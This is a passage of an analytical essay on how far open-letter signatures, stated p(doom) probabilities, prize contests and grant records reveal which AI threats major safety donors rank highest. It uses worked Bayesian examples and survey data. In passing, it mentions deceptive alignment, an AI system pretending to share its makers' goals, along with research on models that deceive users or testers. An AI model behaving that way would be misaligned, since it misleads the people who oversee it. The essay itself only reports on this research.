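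Musk signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. It would be strange if he wanted to halt the largest training runs but did not think extinction deserved much attention, as a literal reading would suggest. He founded xAI the same year, and a six-month halt to training anything bigger than GPT-4 would have helped a newcomer catch up, so he could have signed out of either fear or self-interest. After headlines such as *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), many readers must have associated the letter with him, though he had no part in writing it. He may have objected to the extinction statement, or he may simply not have answered an email. He probably knew about it, since his xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu signed it.

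Moskovitz signed the extinction statement as chief executive of Asana, and his signature is no evidence about Tuna's views. When discussing the pause with Thompson, he said "I'm not on that letter", almost certainly meaning the Future of Life Institute's letter.

Buterin's signature on the extinction statement correctly shows that he worries about extinction. But the statement did not cover his other fear, centralised control, so the signature alone would give a misleading picture of his views.

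### What signers of the pause letter meant by it

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the pause letter's signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, about a quarter. They spoke to 21 people, and the rest filled in written forms.

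Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Several thought a pause was the wrong request. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the reasons were wrong too. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory had not read the whole letter.

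Their reasons for signing were largely tactical. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give cover to companies that wanted to be cautious. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, wanted regulators to act. James Koppel, one of the few who worried most about extinction, wanted to persuade the public to take the risks more seriously. People who sign for such reasons expect the letter to have good effects, and they can expect that even if it is badly wrong about the danger. Donors spend money to get results, so they have at least as much reason as professors to sign tactically.

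The fears were just as varied. Most of the signatories mentioned lost jobs. Others brought up fake kidnapping calls made with cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, badly paid workers who label data, and companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried about people using AI to make toxic agents. Phillip Isola of MIT was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology". Together they named most kinds of AI threat, and they all signed the same letter.

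Although the extinction statement mentions only one outcome, Vardi, Rosman and Isola signed it too, as did at least three others whom Struckman and Kupiec quote. In April 2023 Vardi had told Struckman and Kupiec that "Doomsday is not upon us", that he was taking no position on whether it would come, and that people had to deal with the dangers already present. He may have changed his mind before he signed, but he did not need to, because someone can call extinction a global priority and still worry mostly about present dangers such as phishing emails.

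The study was coursework, and the students say their sample was small and biased. The signatories most eager to talk may have been the ones with reservations, which would make agreement with the letter look rarer than it was. None of the people they name is a major AI safety donor. A billionaire may read a letter more carefully than the signatory who had not finished it, because his signature attracts reporters and people asking for money. The study does establish that informed people sign for reasons other than the ones in the text, and that some signed an extinction warning while other dangers worried them more, but it can't establish what share of donors do this.

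### How far one signature moves the odds

Suppose a donor's greatest fear is equally likely to be loss of control or pandemics. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 80% of donors who rank loss of control first would sign the extinction statement, and 60% of those who rank pandemics first would. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and raises the probability that the donor ranks loss of control first from 50% to 57%, which is too small a change to be of much use.

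A signature would be weak evidence even if the figures were quite different. For a signature to raise the probability that a donor ranks loss of control first from 50% to 90%, such donors would have to be nine times as likely to sign as those who rank pandemics first. If 80% of the donors worried most about loss of control would sign, fewer than 9% of those worried most about pandemics could. That is hard to believe, because people who work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate were among the signatories.

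The same signature is much better evidence of whether the donor takes the danger of extinction seriously at all. If 80% of donors who take it seriously would sign, and only 4% of those who think the idea absurd, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a signature raises a 50% probability to about 95%. So the table is good evidence that Buterin, Gates, Moskovitz and Tallinn all thought in 2023 that AI might conceivably end humanity, but poor evidence of how any of them ranked that danger against others.

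The date of a signature also matters. The Center wrote on the statement's page that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier. If it worked, a donor who says the same thing in 2026 risks less damage to their reputation than one who said it in May 2023, so a late signature is weaker evidence even of concern.

### Refusals and mismatched signatures

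People who still want to use the letters can look at who refused to sign. With the same invented figures, 20% of donors who rank loss of control first would refuse to sign the extinction statement, as would 40% of those who rank pandemics first. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that a donor ranks loss of control first from 50% to 33%, a drop of 17 points, while a signature raises it by 7. When most people would sign a text, a refusal is more informative because it is less common.

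An absent name is rarely a refusal. If half of all donors never receive or open the invitation, 40% of those who rank loss of control first end up on the list, compared with 30% of those who rank pandemics first. A signature still has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, but an absence has a ratio of 60 to 70, which lowers the probability that a donor ranks loss of control first only from 50% to 46%. An absence therefore carries almost none of the information that a refusal would. The "unconfirmed" cells in the table would be weak evidence even if they were changed to "did not sign", and Musk's absence from the extinction statement can't support much. An absence becomes useful when the donor says that it was deliberate.

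Moskovitz offers the best case for comparing the two texts because he signed the extinction statement but said he did not support the pause. The texts differ mainly in that only the pause letter proposes a policy, so someone who signed only the extinction statement was probably objecting to that policy. The comparison therefore tells us about his opinion of a remedy. Like his interview, it leaves unclear whether he feared misuse more than loss of control.

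His opinion of the remedy also changed, and by November 2026 he was telling every frontier company to slow down. An outsider who took his missing signature as settled opposition to slowing AI would have been wrong within four years.

Altman also signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, possibly for quite different reasons. He complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and he ran the company whose next model was its most obvious target. A donor who doubted that pauses work and a chief executive who did not want to stop would both make the same choices.

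A donor's signatures on two letters can show which threat they rank higher only if the letters warn of different threats, rather than just proposing different remedies. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026, warns about companies replacing people and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. A donor who signed it and publicly declined to sign the extinction statement would give real evidence of ranking seizure of power above loss of control. Donors who sign both, as people in this field tend to, give almost no evidence of how they rank the two.

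### Letters since 2023

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's next big letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, endorsed a far stronger demand than signers of the pause letter had. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms people on essentially all mental tasks. The introduction lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, so the harms are as mixed as those in the pause letter.

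The list now has more than 134,000 names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Those two are very unlikely to have had the same AI threat in mind.

Signers of the superintelligence statement may not even agree on what they asked for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought that any reasonable version of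 the policy would have no substantial effect on AI development for the next few years. The pause letter at least made clear which policy a signer had endorsed, though not why.

The earlier arithmetic made a refusal more informative than a signature when signing required no sacrifice. This statement reverses that for donors with money in AI companies, because signing would go against their financial interests. The leading companies have said they want to build superintelligence, so Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's founders would all be asking governments to forbid a goal of the industry they have invested in. Suppose that 20% of donors in their position who rank loss of control first would sign, and 5% of those who rank another threat first. A signature would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a 50% probability that a donor ranks loss of control first to 80%. A refusal would have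 a ratio of 80 to 95 and would lower that probability only to 46%, because donors who rank loss of control first might also refuse in order to protect their investments.

The 2026 letter with the most future donors on it committed its signers to little. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, and said only that society "may need" to use it. Euronews' headline, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026), overstated their request.

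This letter is more specific about the danger than the extinction statement. It describes a catastrophe in which AI systems take over AI research and progress "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Signing it is some evidence that the founders take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that they rank it first. The letter attributes the danger to competition between companies and countries, and an executive who most feared an authoritarian government having the best AI would also want an agreement that bound everyone.

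The signature also doesn't show that Amodei had dropped his January objection to democracies slowing down alone. An international effort would address that objection, so he could sign and still hold it. The request was also addressed to a government and didn't commit Anthropic to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, which would require more of his own employer than the letter does.

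Schulman was one of 76 signatories, out of 1,171, who added a comment. The comments show differences that don't appear in the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried about both misuse and misaligned systems. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote as a foreigner about the liberties of the free world. An outsider trying to rank these people's fears would learn more from one of their comments than from the whole list of signatures.

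Organisations change their requests too, and signing an old statement does not endorse a new one. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver a new pledge to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels this autumn. The pledge, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center kept policy out of its 2023 statement, so citing that statement's signatures as support for the pledge would credit Gates, Buterin and Moskovitz with a policy they had not signed.

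## How much a stated probability of catastrophe reveals

Outsiders look for a person's p(doom), or stated probability of catastrophe, mainly because it appears to show how likely that person thinks extinction is, which a signature on the extinction statement doesn't. The term probably began in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

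One reason to use stated probabilities is that we can compare them, even between people who might both describe themselves as concerned. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, told Buterin in 2024 that someone who thinks the chance of AI going rogue is one in 10,000 should want to speed AI up, because the benefits would far outweigh the risk, while someone who thinks it is one in two should want a massive change of course.

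Giving a number also makes it harder for donors to change their minds quietly, because a donor who says 10% one year and 2% the next will have to explain the difference. In a post on 27 November 2023, Buterin wrote that "My p(doom) is around 0.1", or 10%. When Wiblin asked him the next year whether he still thought so, he said "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". His main reason was that AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, so he thought it less likely that everything would go wrong within five years.

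The change in the number shows that his worry had fallen slightly. His explanation is more useful because it shows that his worry depends on how fast AI improves, so an outsider can guess which way his number would move when progress sped up again.

### What a bare 10% leaves out

People use "doom" for several outcomes. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was often asked about the chance of a really bad outcome. In *My views on “doom”*, Christiano (2023) replied that the answer depends on the version of the question. He separated dying from having a bad future, since AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but gave only about 20% to mass death and about 20% to an AI takeover, and those two overlap. Lists of p(doom) values record his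 as 50%, so a reader who takes "doom" to mean extinction would overstate his estimate by a factor of two and a half.

The date matters just as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Few people expect the danger to stay constant, but if it did, a 10% chance per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean only about 1.4% in the next decade. Without a date, two people could both truthfully give a p(doom) of 10% even though one thinks the coming decade is about seven times as dangerous as the other does.

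People also lose the date when they repeat a figure. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then described his figure as the chance that AI will destroy everyone by 2030, which shortens his ten-year period to about four years. She may have been thinking of Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had started the discussion. He had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

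Some stated probabilities are conditional on somebody building AI as capable as people, while others include the chance that nobody does. Some are conditional on people carrying on as they are now, while others allow for governments and companies reacting in time. This ambiguity is especially awkward for donors because their own grants are part of that reaction. A donor who plans to spend $100 million on making AI safer has to decide whether to count the effect of that money. If the grants work, the donor's estimate will fall, and an outsider might mistake the drop for a loss of interest.

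A speaker may also be averaging in other people's opinions. *P(doom)*, a much-copied list of such estimates, gives two figures for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. His own impression is above 50%, but his figure is 10–20% once he allows for everything else, including the views of people who disagree with him. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

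For an outsider who wants a risk ranking, the most serious omission from a stated p(doom) is the cause of the catastrophe. Two hypothetical donors both say that their p(doom) is 10%. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity the threats do not overlap, so their probabilities add up.

| Threat | Donor A | Donor B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 7% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 2% |
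| Seizure of power | 1% | 7% |
| Total | 10% | 10% |

The two donors rank the threats in opposite orders, but each was certain to say "10%". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an outsider who hears only that number learns nothing about which of them is speaking.

A donor's total caps the probability of each threat only if the donor counts every threat as doom. Donor B might reasonably think that a dictatorship in which everyone survives is terrible but not doom. B's p(doom) would then be 3%, and B would look much less worried than A despite thinking a disaster just as likely.

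One essayist uses "p(doom)" only for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and puts it at 2.6%, but gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A list that recorded only the p(doom) would omit the outcome the essayist considers more likely. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, notes in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon.

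Total probabilities are better suited to ranking AI against other kinds of danger. If a donor gave 10% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, over the same period and for outcomes of the same severity, AI would rank first by probability. Donors seldom give both numbers. Tallinn, for example, gave reasons for ranking AI above synthetic biology in 2021, but no percentages.

### The figures donors have given

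Only three of the donors in this group have publicly reported figures, and the sources vary in quality. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeated his remark and put Musk's estimate at "as high as 20%" without quoting him or giving a date.

| Donor | Figure | When and where | Outcome |
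|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | His own post, November 2023 | "Existential risk" |
| Vitalik Buterin | 8–9% | Interview with 80,000 Hours, 2024 | A terrible outcome "like extinction", in Wiblin's words |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Interview with Axios, September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Undated; a paraphrase in Axios | Unclear |
| Jaan Tallinn | None confirmed | | |
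| Dustin Moskovitz | None confirmed | | |
| Cari Tuna | None confirmed | | |

Buterin's figures are the best documented, but even they cover only part of what he fears. He headed the 2023 post "AI risk 1: existential risk", which implies that he had at least one other AI risk in mind. PauseAI notes beside his figure that it specifically means AI takeover. Wiblin first asked him about any terrible outcome, but a few minutes later treated the same number as the chance of rogue AI. Buterin accepted both descriptions. If he had been counting a permanent dictatorship as a terrible outcome, the two probabilities should have been different. So the number doesn't show how he ranks AI turning on people against the centralised control he also fears, which is the hardest question about him.

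Amodei's phrase, "really, really badly", is even broader. It could cover a pandemic, a war, a takeover by AI or a takeover by a government that has AI, and his January 2026 essay discusses most of these. Lists often show him at 10–25%, a range that the podcaster Liron Shapira attributed to him in an October 2023 post. An outsider can't tell whether his estimate had risen by 2025 or he was quoting the top of that range.

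Musk's stated probability of catastrophe has been relayed by so many sources that it is barely usable. In March 2026 the *P(doom)* list gave his estimate as 10–30%, but the headline of the Business Insider article it cited gave 20%. By December the list gave 10–20%. The Business Insider headline also reported that he thinks people should build AI anyway, so even a reliable 20% would not show that he wants the work to stop.

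The list *P(doom)* has no entry for Tallinn, Moskovitz or Tuna. Filling such gaps with the figure of somebody close to the donor is risky, since lists can be wrong even about the people on them. In March 2026 this one gave 50% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio had put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity at more than 50%. He combined these and other inputs into an overall estimate of about 20%. The list had reported one of the inputs as his overall estimate, and by December its entry had been changed to 20%.

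The March list also put Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, at 50%. In 2022 he had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, so the 50% was not really his figure. An outsider who used it as a stand-in for Moskovitz's opinion would also be attributing it to the wrong person.

### The Future Fund's 15%

Funders can do much better than this. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its working probabilities and offered prizes to anyone who changed them. Nick Beckstead wrote in the announcement that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgments that nobody had examined enough, and that better answers could lead it to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

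| Proposition | Position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Anyone whose analysis moved one of these probabilities to a threshold would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the loss-of-control figure or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%. The fund also arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to check its judging.

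Unlike a bare p(doom), the 15% estimate specifies the outcome, the cause and the condition that people have built AGI. The announcement also defines AGI as AI that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. The estimate lacks only a deadline for the catastrophe itself.

Beckstead's 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and the number would be much lower without that condition. He described spreading his probability of AGI's arrival over the century, with about twice as much weight on the early years as on the final ones. That implies a chance of roughly 40% that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 15% gives 6%, his implied probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity then loses control of it disastrously. He could therefore have honestly answered "15%" or "6%", depending on whether the question included the condition.

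The thresholds are more useful than the probability because they connect it to funding decisions. Beckstead was saying that a figure of 7% or 35% would significantly change the fund's thinking about AI, so an outsider could infer that a move from 15% to 12% would not. Donors who give a p(doom) almost never say how far it would have to fall before they gave to something else, which is what a charity would most like to know.

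A single figure can also conceal how unsure a donor is. One of the entries, Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued that the best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, low enough to win the $1.5 million prize if the fund had agreed. It objected to averaging over estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a donor thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The average is 10%, the same as for a donor who is sure that the risk is 10%. But the unsure donor has much more reason to fund research that would show which estimate is right.

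The fund never finished judging the entries because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying it was very unlikely that anyone would receive the prizes. It is therefore unknown whether any entry would have changed his mind, or whether he would have redirected grants if one had.

It also left the donors' own opinions unknown. According to a footnote in the announcement, the figures were Beckstead's and did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the fund's funders. The fund listed two great dangers from AI, loss of control and concentration of power, but gave a probability only for loss of control. The most careful statement of odds that any large AI safety funder had published therefore did not show which of the two dangers the fund considered greater.

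### Open Philanthropy's range

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy said it would run its own contest, partly so that people who had already started Future Fund entries could use that work. The following March, it offered six prizes totaling $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It asked entrants for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it.

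Open Philanthropy gave the range of opinion among the staff who would judge the essays, rather than a single position. Their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ran from about 5% to about 50%. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%. The judges were colleagues answering the same question, so different definitions can't easily explain the tenfold spread on catastrophe. People can still disagree widely when careful wording has made their numbers comparable. With such a spread, nobody could cite one number as "Open Philanthropy's p(doom)", let alone attribute it to Moskovitz and Tuna, who were not necessarily among the judges.

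Even this question left some things undefined. One reader asked whether a future much worse than it might have been would count as an existential catastrophe. The organisers said this was debatable and that entrants could focus on clearer cases such as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Another reader noted that the question gave a date for AGI but not for the catastrophe, and planned to assume the end of the century.

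The contest drew 135 entries, and Bates won $25,000 for his. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning entries, most of which gave reasons to be less alarmed. One argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

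The list of payments alone could have misled someone into thinking that Open Philanthropy had stopped worrying, because the judges had been looking for the strongest challenges to their own opinions. Schukraft wrote that they did not endorse every conclusion they had rewarded. When a reader asked whether the organisation was now less worried, a staff member replied that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views very much.

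### How wording moves the answer

The best evidence on the effect of wording comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in autumn 2023. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and it worded the question about catastrophe in three ways for different respondents.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
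| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome because people are unable to control advanced AI | 10% |

People's inability to control AI is only one way that AI advances might cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was twice as high for the narrower question. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

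Adding a deadline of 100 years, however, made no difference to the median. Some respondents may already have been thinking of this century, and others may have paid little attention to the date. The choice between mean and median mattered more. With the 100-year deadline, the mean was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A reporter could therefore have accurately given the researchers' average estimate as either 5% or 14%.

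Forecasts of timing were even more sensitive to wording. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date moved to 2116. These forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between two similar questions is still a reason to be careful when comparing answers.

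If naming a cause in the question can double the median answer of hundreds of researchers, a twofold gap between two donors who answered different questions is poor evidence that they disagree. Buterin's 10% and Musk's 20% might reflect the same degree of worry. A gap between 1% and 50% would be too large for wording alone to explain. Later surveys do not show how much this effect matters today because they rarely vary the question. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, whose median was 25%, asked for the combined probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

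### After the alarm of September 2026

Until the second week of September 2026, most of these figures circulated among people who were used to them. Then Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger backed him, giving a figure of more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, and many readers learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Within a few days, people were interpreting Hubinger's remark as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut.

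Axios suggested that inside a laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of a disaster.

Some critics wanted people to stop giving numbers at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) objected that giving a probability implies expertise, although "nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction event" and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk thought the 10% gave a wild claim scientific authority.

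These are good reasons not to treat Hubinger's figure as a measurement of the danger. They matter much less for learning what a donor believes, which requires only an honest report of the donor's opinion. In 2022, Beckstead explicitly presented the Future Fund's probabilities as opinions, writing that they were the odds at which he would be willing to bet either way and did not come from detailed models with strong evidence behind them.

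The alarm may still have made the reports less honest. A donor who watched what happened to Hubinger has a reason to keep a high number private, or to describe the risk with an adjective instead. Coxon had already claimed, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear elsewhere. If Coxon is right, Amodei's public 25% might be lower than the figure he gives to colleagues. But Coxon was describing people who run laboratories, not donors, and he had just left a laboratory in protest.

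Christiano's case also fits. In 2023 he published a set of probabilities. In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) led with those words. But a board member has reasons to choose words carefully whatever the public mood, and he was hardly playing down the danger, since he also said that most people could die.

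No donor is known to have withheld or withdrawn a probability because of the alarm. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of it, and Moskovitz told companies to stop racing two months later, so both kept speaking publicly about the danger. But calling for caution is easier than stating a probability, and a donor who had decided never to state one again would not necessarily announce it.

If some of the more worried donors have gone quiet, the remaining figures will understate how worried donors are. Suppose five donors privately put the risk at 5% and five put it at 30%. When all ten speak, the average is 17.5%. If three of the more worried donors decide that the publicity isn't worth it, the average of the other seven falls to about 12%, although nobody has changed their mind. Donors who still give a high figure now take a bigger risk with their reputations than they did in 2023, so the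 figure is better evidence of what they believe than it would have been then.

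## The case for judging donors by their money

Donors who have stopped stating their odds since September 2026 may still be giving, and some outsiders would rather judge donors by their grants anyway. They argue that grants are better evidence than statements because grants cost the donor money and force a choice. Interviewers seldom make a donor choose, so a donor can tell them that rogue AI, pandemics and dictatorship are all urgent. But a million dollars spent on rogue AI can't be spent on the other two.

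Grants also leave records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes tables of who received what, and American private foundations must list their grants in public annual tax returns. An outsider can total the grants, compare them from year to year, and check them against what the donor was saying at the time.

Donation records are most useful when they conflict with what the donor says. Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, for example, is less than a tenth of 1% of what his foundation now holds, and most of the foundation's recent giving went elsewhere. Judged by that record, he cares much less about AI safety than his warnings imply. He could point out that he also gave tens of millions of dollars to OpenAI when it was purely a non-profit, though whether that counts as a gift to AI safety depends on one's opinion of OpenAI.

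### What a choice can show

Economists call this approach revealed preference. Paul Samuelson set out the idea in a 1938 article, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, to explain what people buy without guessing at their feelings. If a shopper buys basket *x* when she could have afforded basket *y*, she reveals that she prefers *x*. If she is consistent, she will buy *y* on another day only if she can't afford *x*.

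Let *p* be the list of prices on the first day, so that basket *x* costs *p·x*. If she buys *x* when *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, and later buys *y* at prices *p′*, then *p′·x* must be greater than *p′·y*. Someone who breaks this rule has either changed her mind or never had a stable preference.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two proposals that cost $10 million each, one to study AI systems that deceive their users and one to detect new viruses. If it funds the deception study, then by Samuelson's reasoning it prefers that grant to the other. It may still fear viruses as much as deceptive AI or more, since the virus team may have been weak. Because the choice ranks grants, it comes closest to ranking threats by how much good the next dollar would do. An outsider also has to know that the foundation considered the virus proposal, and most grant lists include only the funded proposals.

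Amartya Sen made a deeper objection in 1973, arguing in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that a choice alone does not show the reason for it. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. Suppose both keep quiet because they feel they owe it to each other. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would get them wrong, because each still wants the shortest sentence for himself.

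Donors may also give out of loyalty. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and a founder may keep funding an institute long after he has come to think another group's work is more urgent.

### How much people overstate

The best evidence that people's words are an unreliable guide to their actions comes from environmental economists, who often ask people what they would pay for things that aren't sold, such as a cleaner river. Experimenters check these answers by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. A ratio of 2 means that people named twice what they paid.

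List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 such studies and found that people overstated by a factor of about 3 on average when the money was imaginary. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, thought the problem was smaller. Some of the earlier studies had used different methods to ask for the imaginary and real sums, which could have caused part of the gap. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies and 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of imaginary to real sums was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results, one of them above 25, pulled up the mean.

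Newer reviews differ on how much people overstate what they would pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, looked at 77 studies of things people buy for themselves and found an average overstatement of 21%, with larger overstatements for expensive products.

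All of this is a reason to discount what donors say, but it casts less doubt on their rankings than on their numbers. If a donor overstates everything by the same factor, the order does not change. Suppose a donor says he would give $60 million to prevent loss of control and $40 million to prevent pandemics. If he overstates both by a factor of 2, he would really give $30 million and $20 million, and loss of control still comes first. If he overstates loss of control by a factor of 3, perhaps because his friends all talk about it, and pandemics by only 1.35, he would really give $20 million and about $30 million, and pandemics come first. To challenge the rankings, a sceptic has to show that donors exaggerate some fears more than others, which these experiments did not test because they compared kinds of goods.

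Murphy and colleagues found that people's overstatement of what they would pay grows with the amount, but this pattern can't be extrapolated to billionaires. One of the experiments they discuss asked members of a church group what they would pay for an electric juicer, and the largest group average for a stated payment in their data was $301. Their simplest equation, which predicts real payments from stated ones, fits small sums well, but for a promise of $10 million it predicts a payment of more than $500 million.

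Among donors, the closest parallel to these experiments is a pledge. Tallinn's pledge for 2024 was about 80% of what he reports giving, so he understated. That is one donor in one year, and he is unusually easy to hold to account because he published his pledge with a formula. Even if the Anthropic founders overstated threefold, like the average subject in List and Gallet's review, they would still give about $37 billion.

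Murphy and colleagues found that people exaggerated less when they chose between options than when they had to name a price. They suggest that choosing makes people think about the alternatives. For interviewing donors, this favors questions like Perry's in 2021, which had Tallinn compare AI with three other dangers, over asking a donor how worried he is about AI.

### From a list of grants to a ranking

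An analyst who judges donors by their money has to infer their ranking of threats from their grants. She uses judgement at every step as she collects a donor's grants, assigns each one to a threat, adds up the dollars under each threat, and compares the shares.

Some of a donor's giving is hard to find. Tallinn has said that about half of his does not appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's page. Donors can also give through companies or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that need not disclose which donor funded which grant. Even published grants may be listed under a heading the analyst doesn't check. Coefficient Giving asks for work on viruses engineered with AI tools through its biosecurity programme, so an analyst who collected only the grants labelled "AI" would miss much of what Coefficient spends on AI-assisted pandemics and conclude that it hardly worries about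 them.

The answer depends most on how grants are assigned to threats. A hypothetical donor has made $100 million in grants: $30 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, $20 million for detecting pathogens, $15 million for work against concentrations of power, and $35 million for testing what new AI models can do. The testing might look for models that deceive their testers, help a novice make a virus, or could be used by a government to spy on everyone. The table shows the donor's shares under four ways of treating the testing grant.

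| Treatment of the testing grant | Loss of control | Engineered pandemic | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counted under loss of control | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| All counted under pandemics | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Split equally three ways | 42% | 32% | 27% |
| Left out | 46% | 31% | 23% |

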